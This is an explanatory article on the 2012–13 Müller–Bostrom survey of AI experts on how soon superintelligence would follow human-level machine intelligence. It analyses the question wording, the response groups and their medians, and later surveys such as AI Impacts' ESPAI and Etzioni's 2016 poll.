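# How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI: the Müller–Bostrom expert survey of 2012–13

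## What the survey asked

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, asked four groups of AI experts how soon machines far better than any human would follow machines that match people at most jobs. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

Some people took the prospect of superintelligent machines seriously and worried about the risks, while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion in the field divided. They wrote a short online questionnaire, dated September 2012, and sent it by invitation to the participants of a philosophy-of-AI conference and of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, to the members of the Greek AI association, and to the 100 most cited authors in AI. It had four multiple-choice questions: which research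 approaches would contribute most, when machines would match people at most jobs, how soon much better machines would follow, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity in the long run. It ended with a few questions about the respondent and an optional comment box. In the invitation, Müller and Bostrom explained that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence* (2014). They later stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, and they warned readers not to treat the numbers as well-founded predictions.

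The results came out more than once. Müller and Bostrom published a three-page version, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in the newsletter *AI Matters* in 2014. The full chapter, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2016 in a volume that Müller edited. The same chapter was posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, and readers who find it there sometimes mistake it for a new study, though the survey answers date from 2012 and 2013.

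### The terms

The questionnaire begins by defining a high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as one that can "carry out most human professions at least as well ...". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because the existing ones were tied to particular groups and ideas, and someone who rejects the idea behind a term cannot easily assign it a probability. "Singularity" belongs to a particular school of futurists, who use it for a point at which machine progress escapes human control. "Artificial general intelligence" is associated with one research community, and many other AI researchers did not want to identify with it. Müller and Bostrom also wanted to avoid "human-level", which suggests that intelligence can be measured on a single scale with people at one point on it. A definition based on jobs requires no such scale, and no theory of how the machine works or whether it understands anything.

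The caution only partly worked, since AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a group that collects AI forecasts, still describes the respondents' dates as dates for "human-level machine intelligence", citing Bostrom. HLMI already had that meaning in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), which reported an informal poll at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. There it meant a human-level machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity and social skills. That is a higher bar for mental work than the later survey's "most professions". Thirty-five people replied to the 2011 poll, and their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

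The 2011 poll had no question about the gap between human-level machines and much better ones. The closest question requested a milestone after which HLMI would follow within five years, which concerns the period before HLMI. Another question, about good and bad consequences, grouped "human-level (and beyond human-level)" machines together. The poll therefore has no earlier figure to compare with the 10% and the 75%.

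Three other terms are relevant, although the takeoff question doesn't use them. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The scenarios in Bostrom's book range from minutes to centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from an online reading group. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply.

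An intelligence explosion would be one cause of a fast takeoff, but there are others. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom expected AIs to help build better AIs, but he also expected processors to keep getting faster and funding to jump once machines reached human level. Müller and Bostrom's third question, the takeoff question, covers only elapsed time, so two respondents could both pick 75% even if one had self-improving software in mind and the other only bigger budgets.

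### The question, part by part

For the takeoff question, respondents were asked to assume that "such HLMI will at some point exist". They then estimated how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would appear within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

The opening assumption makes the answer a conditional forecast, a probability that takes HLMI as given, so a respondent who thought HLMI very unlikely could still answer 90%. This is a sensible way to separate the two issues, but not everyone accepted the assumption. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the website of the philosophy-of-AI conference, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke objects that the survey forces non-believers to assume something they don't believe, and asks whether that would make the answers very hard to interpret.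 J. Mark Bishop, who doubted that any algorithm could supply the general understanding involved, wrote that the wording forced him to answer "never" on the date of HLMI and "zero" on what came next. He answered zero because he rejected the premise, but another respondent might have answered zero because they expected progress to stall after HLMI, and the data don't show which reason applies.

For the question about dates, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The takeoff question has its own premise and does not repeat this assumption. The omission could matter because disruption might start when HLMI arrives. Bostrom had written in 1998 that strong political forces might oppose development beyond the human level. Respondents who expected a ban or a war had to decide for themselves whether to lower their probability to account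 for it.

Respondents chose each probability from a drop-down menu in steps of 1%. One respondent found it hard to choose between numbers such as 90% and 97% when the natural answers were "high" and "very high", so the 1% steps probably suggest more precision than people's estimates had. This question fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the reverse of the question about dates. Each person therefore gave probabilities only for 2 and 30 years after human-level AI, and the answers don't show how the probability was spread over the 28 years in between. They also don't show what respondents expected after 30 years. If someone chose 75%, the remaining 25% could mean that superintelligence would arrive in year 31, in year 300, or never.

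The body of the chapter has "every human" where the questionnaire in its appendix has "any human". Respondents evidently saw "any", since Pei Wang, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, and an anonymous colleague both quote it that way in their comments to PT-AI. The difference should not have changed many answers, because in ordinary English a machine that beats any human also beats the best one.

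The order of the phrases causes more ambiguity than the choice between "any" and "every". On the natural reading, the machine outperforms everyone, including the best practitioner, in each of most professions. On a much weaker reading, the machine outperforms any given person in most professions, though not necessarily in that person's own. HLMI would nearly meet this weaker standard as soon as it existed. A brilliant surgeon is usually not also an accountant, welder or translator, so a machine with ordinary competence at most jobs would already outperform her at nearly everything except surgery. It seems unlikely that many respondents read the question this way, since it would then be almost pointless, but "any" does suggest the weaker reading a little more than "every" does.

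### Which professions, and how many

Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they could have specified what "most" meant in the definition of HLMI. The word is also ambiguous in the takeoff question, since "most professions" could be measured by job titles or by workers, with different results. An anonymous respondent pointed out that the target is easier to meet if "scientist" is one profession and harder if it is split into hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher". The respondent also asked whether a program built for a single profession would qualify, or whether the machine had to learn the profession through something like a human education. If purpose-built programs qualified, the respondent was unsure whether the target had already been met by the time of the survey.

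Others who wrote to PT-AI had different worries about the same phrase. Bishop distinguished between several systems that each do one tightly specified job well and a single system that does all of those jobs well. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer expected the whole range of professions to have changed by the time anything like HLMI existed, which would mean respondents were forecasting performance at jobs nobody could yet list. Caspar Bowden, a privacy advocate, asked whether the definition presupposed android bodies. He wrote that an AI could plausibly be a doctor or a lawyer without one, but not a tennis player. If physical jobs make up a large share of "most professions", even very rapid progress in reasoning might not meet the definition until robots improved.

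However one counts professions, "most professions" requires less than the "virtually all domains" in the definition of superintelligence. A machine that far surpassed the best people in 60% of professions and was mediocre in the rest would meet the survey's condition. The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, from the same online group, explain what "superintelligence" means in the 10% and 75% figures by quoting the survey question. That is the right way to read the figures, because the respondents gave probabilities for the question as worded, and Müller and Bostrom added the word "superintelligence" when they wrote up the results.

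### The case of the accountant

Bowden thought an AI could plausibly be a run-of-the-mill accountant. Such an AI would prepare accounts and tax returns about as well as a typical accountant, make about as many mistakes, and fail on the same awkward cases. If it could do as well in most other professions, it would be an HLMI, and the survey's time to superintelligence would be counted from when it first existed.

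To stop the clock, the machine has to overtake the better half of the profession, then the best accountant alive, and then pull well clear of that person. It (or some other machine, since the question does not require a descendant of the first) has to manage the same in most other professions. Write T for the performance of a typical practitioner, B for that of the best, and m for the margin that "greatly" demands. The start requires T and the finish requires B + m, so the distance between them is

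(B − T) + m.

The first part, B − T, is the gap between the best people and typical people in a trade, so it doesn't depend on machines. Its size varies by trade. The best cashier may be only modestly better than a typical one, while the best mathematician can do things that a typical mathematician could not do in a lifetime. T is also ambiguous, because the definition refers to a typical human, not a typical accountant, and a typical human cannot prepare a company's accounts at all. Taken literally, the definition makes T much lower and the interval longer.

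However, machines do not improve evenly across jobs. By the time a machine reaches T in enough professions to count as "most", it will long since have passed T in the easier ones, and it may have passed B in some of them. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich commented that computers were already superhuman along many dimensions. A machine may therefore have covered part of the distance before the period the survey asked about begins.

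The survey did not specify how large m should be, and some jobs may not allow a large m. One anonymous respondent contrasted assembling cars, where a machine might reach 100% or higher, with training people, where the result depends on how well humans can learn. Accountancy is limited too, because once a tax return is correct and claims everything the law allows, a better accountant can do little more than prepare it faster or more cheaply.

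Perhaps the largest gap in the survey's wording is that it leaves unclear whether greater speed alone would count. Suppose a machine never becomes a better accountant than its typical human colleague but finishes a week's work in a minute, for pennies. David Davenport, another respondent, held that humans are general-purpose learners and that machines could in principle do nothing more, yet he still expected them to outperform people through speed, memory and communication. In 1998 Bostrom called this "weak superintelligence", meaning roughly human abilities at a much higher speed. He illustrated it with hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months. On that schedule the machine accountant would run about 2.5 times as fast after two years (2 to the power 24/18) and about a million times as fast after thirty years, or twenty doublings. A respondent who counted speed and trusted the schedule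 should have put the thirty-year chance close to 100%. Faster hardware alone would not justify that estimate for a respondent who required better judgement, and at least one commenter doubted that very fast computers could ever be "better at being people than people are".

Copies raise a similar difficulty. Ten thousand instances of the accountant could take over the work of a large firm as soon as someone paid for the computers. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition they would not be a superintelligence, because he excluded companies and the scientific community as not being single intellects. The takeoff question has no such exclusion, and its phrase "machine intelligence", without an article, can refer to many machines as well as one. A respondent who counted the copies together could reasonably have given a high probability even for takeoff within two years.

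The survey also doesn't specify whether the humans in the comparison can use tools. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that it seemed to assume "un-augmented human performance". Accountants already work with software, and after HLMI arrives the best of them will presumably use that too. If the standard is how well they perform with their tools, it rises whenever the tools improve, and a machine could get much better at accountancy without getting much further ahead of the best accountants.

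## What the experts answered and how the groups differed

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups with little in common except an interest in AI, and received 170 responses. The groups disagreed sharply about how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of HLMI. The median answer was well below the headline figure of 75% in three groups and well above it in the fourth.

### The four groups

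The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. One keynote speaker was Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The participants received the questionnaire in November 2012, and 43 (49%) answered. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, which explains some of the non-responses.

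The AGI group had a very different outlook. Its 111 members were committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence, and the vast majority did technical work. They had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organised one and hosted the other. The participants heard about the survey at the meeting and received it about ten days later, and 72 answered (65%).

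The other two groups were mostly technical researchers with no such connection to Müller and Bostrom. EETN, the Greek AI association, had about 250 members, all of whom had published. Müller and Bostrom could not get the members' individual email addresses, so they wrote to the association's mailing list in April 2013, and 26 people answered (10%). For TOP100, they took the 100 most cited authors in AI from the publication database Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013, replacing those who had died. This group was senior, older than the average academic, and included many Americans. Of the 100, 29 answered (29%).

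People in the PT-AI and AGI groups knew who Müller and Bostrom were. The two assumed that most people in the other groups had never heard of them, and thought the response rates reflected this difference. About two thirds of the responses (115 of 170) came from people who had attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Most respondents (107) gave computer science as their home field, and only 20 gave philosophy.

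The 170 responses probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Several people belonged to more than one group. They got the questionnaire once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each group. If anything, this double counting makes the groups look more alike than they were.

Some summaries get the basic numbers wrong. AI Impacts lists PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered. It also gives TOP100, the group of most cited authors, the same dates for HLMI as the whole sample. That group's median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, ten years later than the pooled figure.

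### The answers

The table has all the results that Müller and Bostrom published for the takeoff question. They gave means and standard deviations only for the whole sample and did not report how many of the 170 respondents answered this question.

| Group | Responses | Rate | Within 2 years: median | Within 2 years: mean (SD) | Within 30 years: median | Within 30 years: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
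| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | – | 60% | – |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | – | 90% | – |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | – | 55% | – |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | – | 50% | – |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 19% (24) | 75% | 62% (35) |

For a transition within two years, the mean answer was 19%, nearly twice the median of 10%. Half the respondents gave 10% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 28%. Some experts evidently took a very quick transition seriously.

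At thirty years the mean is below the median because the long tail is now on the sceptical side. Half the respondents gave 75% or more, so the other half averaged at most 49%. Bishop, with his zero, was presumably in that lower half.

The standard deviation of 35 points is also large for a scale from 0 to 100. If people had picked numbers at random, with every number equally likely, it would have been about 29. The real answers were more spread out than that, which happens when many people choose numbers near the two ends. The midpoint of roughly 75% therefore does not represent a typical expert's view.

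### How the mix of groups makes the headline

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the responses. Its thirty-year median was 90%, while no other group's was above 60%, and the pooled median was 75%. The pooled median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

A rough way to see the effect is to average the four thirty-year medians with different weights. If each group counts in proportion to its responses, the average is

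(43 × 60 + 72 × 90 + 26 × 55 + 29 × 50) / 170 ≈ 70%.

The figure falls to about 64% if all four groups are weighted equally, and to about 62% if they are weighted by the number of people invited, mainly because EETN then has 46% of the weight. Leaving out the AGI group and weighting the rest by responses gives about 56%.

These averages are only a rough guide, since an average of medians is not the median of the combined answers. The 70% average uses the same weights as the actual pooled median but still differs from it by five points, and the other averages could easily be off by as much. No weighting is obviously right, either. Weighting by invitations makes each Greek respondent represent almost ten members of the association, nearly all of whom did not respond. The four groups were never meant to be a sample of one larger population, so their medians are probably best read separately.

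The two-year figure varies much less, from 8% to 11% under the same three weightings, so the low probability of superintelligence within two years does not depend on how many AGI researchers answered.

The differences between the medians of 50%, 55% and 60% could easily be due to chance, but the AGI group's 90% is too far from them for that. If the 29 answers from TOP100 were spread as widely as those of the whole sample, their median has a standard error of about 8 points (1.25 × 35 / √29, a formula that assumes a bell-shaped spread and is only rough here).

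It is harder to say whether to discount the AGI group. People who choose to work on general intelligence are likely to be those who expect it to succeed. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out, about the dates for HLMI, that AGI researchers could also be optimistic because they understand the research better, if it really is promising and they are closest to it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the AGI group's view was unusual in 2013, so a figure that depends so heavily on that view is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought.

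In the chapter's abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts "expect that systems will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years". In the abstract of the shorter 2014 version, they went further and reported "an agreement among experts" on this. The TOP100 median was 50%, so at least half of the most cited authors who answered put the probability of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at 50% or lower. The EETN median was only slightly higher, at 55%. The claim that experts expect superintelligence within thirty years is fair for the pooled sample and for the AGI group, but the groups did not agree. In the body of the chapter, Müller and Bostrom describe the thirty-year probability as "significant", which fits all four groups.

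With the individual answers, one could reweight the results properly, count how many people gave zero, and see whether the AGI group was united around 90% or split. Müller and Bostrom promised to put the raw data on the PT-AI conference website, with names removed unless respondents had chosen to sign. In July 2014, *Questionnaire* (Müller and Bostrom 2014), a version of the form for the general public, directed visitors to a results page there. By November 2026, that page only described where to find the chapter and had no data. The best remaining lead is a link to an archived data file of the expert results, in the source list of *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Luke Muehlhauser 2015), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

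### The people who did not answer

AI researchers who consider the survey's subject silly were probably the least likely to fill it in. Müller and Bostrom anticipated this, and in the invitation they asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Dreyfus still refused. He told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", that to talk of imminent superintelligence was to ignore the failure of all work in AI, and that the exercise was a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom printed his reply with his permission and called it characteristic.

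Some doubters took part. Of the 170 respondents, 28 chose "never" for the date by which HLMI would be 90% likely, and about 18% ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to it. But the survey can't show how many doubters were among the people who left the other 379 invitations unanswered.

To find out, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out AGI because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they did not know which of its members had responded. Three people gave in. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI much earlier than their group, putting the even chance 25 years before its median, or around 2025. The one from PT-AI was later than the group's median, by 169 years in the case of the 90% date, although slightly earlier than its mean. (A few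 respondents with very distant dates had pulled the mean far into the future.)

Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later HLMI, but admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. Muehlhauser thought the two TOP100 replies were some evidence, though not much. Even that may overstate their value, because 25 of the 28 still did not reply when pressed, and if strong sceptics are the hardest people to persuade to respond, they would be among those 25.

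The follow-up provides no evidence on the takeoff question, because Müller and Bostrom published only a comparison of the dates for HLMI and did not report what the three late respondents said about the years after it. The dates are a poor substitute, because the takeoff question assumes that HLMI already exists. If people like Dreyfus had answered, they might have written zero, as Bishop did, which would have lowered the 75% figure, or they might have given any other number.

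### Whether they were the right experts

In a comment on the PT-AI survey, which he also answered, Bishop suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the respondents came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually worked in AI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, also criticised the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He counted only the 29 respondents from TOP100 as leading experts. He noted that the largest group came from an AGI conference, that its members were the keenest to respond, and that one would expect them to be predisposed towards an early HLMI.

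Walsh later ran a larger survey with the same definition of HLMI. The median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 authors from leading AI conferences and 2039 among readers of a news website. Müller and Bostrom's pooled date of 2040 was closer to the interested laypeople's answer than to the AI researchers'. Walsh did not ask about takeoff, but his criticism applies even more strongly to Müller and Bostrom's results on that question. The AGI and TOP100 groups differed by only ten years on the date for an even chance of HLMI, but their median probabilities for superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI were 90% and 50%.

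Muehlhauser argued that TOP100 was the only sample in any survey up to then whose participants were mostly AI scientists, were not mostly enthusiasts for HLMI, and had been chosen by an objective criterion. Its members were eminent, and the researchers who signed their comments on the survey include Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Benjamin Kuipers. But relying on the TOP100 figures alone is risky, because 71 of the 100 did not answer and career citations reward past achievement, which may have little to do with foresight. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, one participant compared AI researchers to excellent bakers, who are not necessarily good at predicting the future of the cake industry.

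Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed a different group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, members honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied (41%), including, according to Walsh, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

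Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the poll did not contradict Bostrom's figures. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put even a 50% chance of HLMI more than 25 years away, so most Fellows could be expected to say the same about superintelligence. Russell, one of the Fellows, had himself ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni had taken that answer to mean that he saw no threat, because 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended his article as a source of unique data, and left the disagreement about the details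 for time to settle.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the two sets of dates are compatible. However, they defended Bostrom's survey by pointing to the 100 most cited researchers, whose median probability for superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 50%, not the 75% that people usually quote.

Etzioni's poll can't show which figure is better, because it had no question about HLMI. A Fellow who expected HLMI in 2060 and superintelligence in 2061 would have ticked the same box as one who expected HLMI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2100. The 20 "never" answers are just as hard to interpret, since some Fellows may have thought machines would never match people, and others that machines would match people but not surpass them.

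## How later surveys changed the question and what they found

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run since 2016, includes the question closest to the 2012–13 takeoff question. In the rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median probability of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 50% or 60%, compared with 75% in 2012–13. ESPAI surveyed different people and used different definitions of both HLMI and superintelligence, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that experts had become more sceptical.

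### Who ESPAI surveys

ESPAI surveys researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues until 2023, when it expanded the list to six, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

A fourth round took place in 2024. AI Impacts announces its results on its home page under the title "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers". The announcement has no figures for the takeoff question, so only the first three rounds are available for comparison.

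ESPAI's recruitment was less likely than the 2012–13 survey's to attract people with a special interest in the subject. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore seem unlikely to have dominated the results.

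ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, compared with 31% for the 2012–13 survey. To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. ESPAI therefore under-represents eminent researchers, who made up the entire TOP100 group.

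### The two wordings

| | 2012–13 survey | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start: HLMI | Does most professions at least as well as a typical human | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Finish: superintelligence | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Is vastly better than humans at all professions, where vastly cheaper also counts |
| Time allowed | 2 and 30 years | 2 and 30 years |

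AI Impacts explains in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it redefined HLMI partly because it feared people had taken the term to mean a fairly low level of performance. Under the new definition, the time to superintelligence is measured from a much later point. The 2012–13 survey measured it from when a machine could do most jobs, including accounting, about as well as an ordinary human worker. ESPAI measures it from when machines can do every task, including accounting, surgery and house wiring, better and more cheaply than human workers.

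Starting the count later should raise the probabilities. By the time machines master the hardest task, they will have had years to surpass humans at the easier ones. If "human workers" includes the best workers, machines will already have closed the gap between typical and top human performance, and only the extra margin beyond it will remain. AI research is also one of the tasks, so machines will by then be able to do all the work of improving AI.

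However, the definition tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the two years could start before anyone has put the machines to work and pass without much help from them.

The end point is harder to reach in one respect, because machines must be vastly better than humans at all professions instead of most. One exception is enough to rule it out. When defining HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, but the takeoff question doesn't repeat this instruction for professions. A respondent who thought people would always prefer a human priest could reasonably have given a lower probability.

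AI Impacts spelled out "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", which makes the threshold much easier to reach. A machine accountant that never became more capable would qualify once it was cheap enough, and it is already cheaper than a human at the start of the period the question covers. If computing costs fell in line with Bostrom's 1998 hardware schedule, the machine would be about a million times cheaper to run after thirty years.

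Anyone who took the clause literally and expected such a fall should have given a thirty-year probability close to 100%. At least half the respondents in every round gave 60% or less, so many of them probably overlooked the clause or were thinking of costs that cheaper computing would not remove, such as robot bodies and materials.

The changes therefore shift answers in different directions, and nobody knows how large each effect is. AI Impacts could have measured the net effect by giving a random part of the sample the old wording, as it did with variants of other questions, but it used only the new wording for this question.

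### The takeoff answers

The table shows the median probabilities of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI, with the most cited authors from the 2012–13 survey in a separate row.

| Survey | Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all groups | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| 2012–13, TOP100 only | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
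| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 (282 on this question) | 10% | 60% |

Far fewer people answered the takeoff question than took the survey. AI Impacts gives many of its questions to randomly chosen respondents to keep the survey short, and in 2023 about one in ten received this one. Because the selection was random, the 282 who answered should still represent the whole sample. If their answers were as spread out as those of 2012–13, the thirty-year median has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points (1.25 × 35 / √282), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 60% and 75%.

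The make-up of the earlier sample could explain much of the apparent fall in confidence. ESPAI's thirty-year medians lie in the same range as those of every 2012–13 group except AGI. ESPAI surveys working AI researchers, who are less eminent than the members of TOP100 but more like them than like the people at a conference on general intelligence. If so, AI researchers as a whole never held the 75% view, and their confidence did not fall. The changes in wording make this less certain, because they could have raised or lowered ESPAI's figures by an unknown amount. Still, 50–60% is probably a better single estimate of what AI researchers thought than 75%.

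The surveys hardly differ at two years. ESPAI's 10% matches the pooled figure and is slightly above the 5% from TOP100, but that gap means little because the TOP100 group had only 29 people.

The takeoff answers also seem largely unrelated to the expected date of HLMI. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the takeoff medians stayed at 10% and 60%. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved only from 2061 to 2060, while the thirty-year probability rose by ten percentage points.

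That rise may be less significant than it looks. People tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 50% to 60% when only a few change their answers. The same habit could also hide a real shift between 2022 and 2023.

The takeoff question is about what would happen after HLMI, so a researcher impressed by ChatGPT could expect HLMI sooner without changing their answer. But if HLMI comes earlier and the interval between it and superintelligence stays the same, superintelligence comes earlier too. The unchanged 60% therefore doesn't mean that researchers' expectations about superintelligence didn't change in 2023.

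### The two companion questions

ESPAI has two other questions about what follows HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording of both. The first is about the speed of progress rather than the ability of machines, and respondents gave the probability that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The medians were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty years in all three rounds.

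The second presents an argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The 299 answers from 2023 were:

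| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

As in 2016 and 2022, the median answer was "about even chance", but only just, because 47% of answers fell in the two lowest categories and 29% in the two highest. If answers were spread evenly within each category, the median would be about 44%. Grace and colleagues note that a majority (53%) chose "about even" or higher, but a larger majority (71%) chose "about even" or lower.

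The answers to the two companion questions are reasonably consistent. The argument's five-year window falls between the two-year and thirty-year periods in the speed-up question, so the probability of a speed-up within five years should be between 20% and 80%. Linear interpolation gives about 26%. If the yearly chance of a speed-up stayed at the level implied by 20% in two years, the figure would be about 43% (1 − 0.8^2.5), close to the 44% above. The match is partly luck, because judging an argument "broadly correct" is different from forecasting an event, especially when the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect. The five-year window also starts when AI does nearly all research, which might happen before or after HLMI.

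Respondents considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than superintelligence both at two years (20% against 10%) and at thirty (80% against 60%). One possible explanation is that they expected faster research to come first, with vastly better machines as one of its results. Some may also have expected the speed-up to come too late in the thirty years to have its full effects, or thought that machines could never be vastly better than people in a few professions.

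The medians can't show whether any one person reasoned this way, because each respondent in 2023 received only one of the three questions. In 2016 some people received two, which allowed AI Impacts to calculate how closely their answers were related. The 2023 design still works for comparing the opinions of the whole sample, since the questions were assigned at random. But the 20-point gap at thirty years is between the medians of two groups, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of researchers expected a speed-up without superintelligence.

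Summing up the three results, Grace and colleagues wrote that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it "substantial credence". This summary is fair for the first two to five years after HLMI, but over thirty years the median participant did expect technological progress to become dramatically faster.

### How the form of the question affects the answer

A survey can ask when something will happen by fixing the probability and asking for the year ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), or by fixing the year and asking for the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both. ESPAI randomly assigned each respondent one of the two forms for its questions about the dates of HLMI and other milestones, and the answers to the two forms did not agree.

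Forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In the 2023 round, people asked in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said 17, while the answers of people asked how likely HLMI was by given dates implied 34. In 2016, the median answer to the first question was 40 years, but people asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

The 2016 results for particular jobs suggest that the effect is larger for more distant events. Respondents to both forms of the question gave truck drivers' work an even chance of being automated within 10 years. For AI researchers' work, one group gave an even chance within 50 years, while the other gave only a 10% chance.

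This matters for the takeoff question because both the 2012–13 survey and ESPAI asked it only with fixed years, the form that produces later forecasts. If the effect carries over, asking how many years after HLMI there would be an even chance of superintelligence would have produced shorter estimates. The 2016 median was a 50% chance within thirty years. If this form had also halved that interval, as it halved the time to HLMI in 2023, the same researchers would have answered about fifteen years.

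Neither survey tested this. The effect might be weaker for the takeoff question, whose time horizons start at an imagined event instead of the present. It might also be weaker for the two-year horizon than for the thirty-year one.

The problem is more awkward in the 2012–13 survey because Müller and Bostrom used both forms of question. The form they used for HLMI tends to produce early dates, and the form they used for takeoff tends to produce long intervals. Adding the two to get a date for superintelligence combines two errors that probably point in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

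ESPAI's forecasts also depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In 2023 one group forecast the date of HLMI, which ESPAI defines by tasks. Another group forecast the date of full automation of labour, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labour should come at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. But the forecast for an even chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

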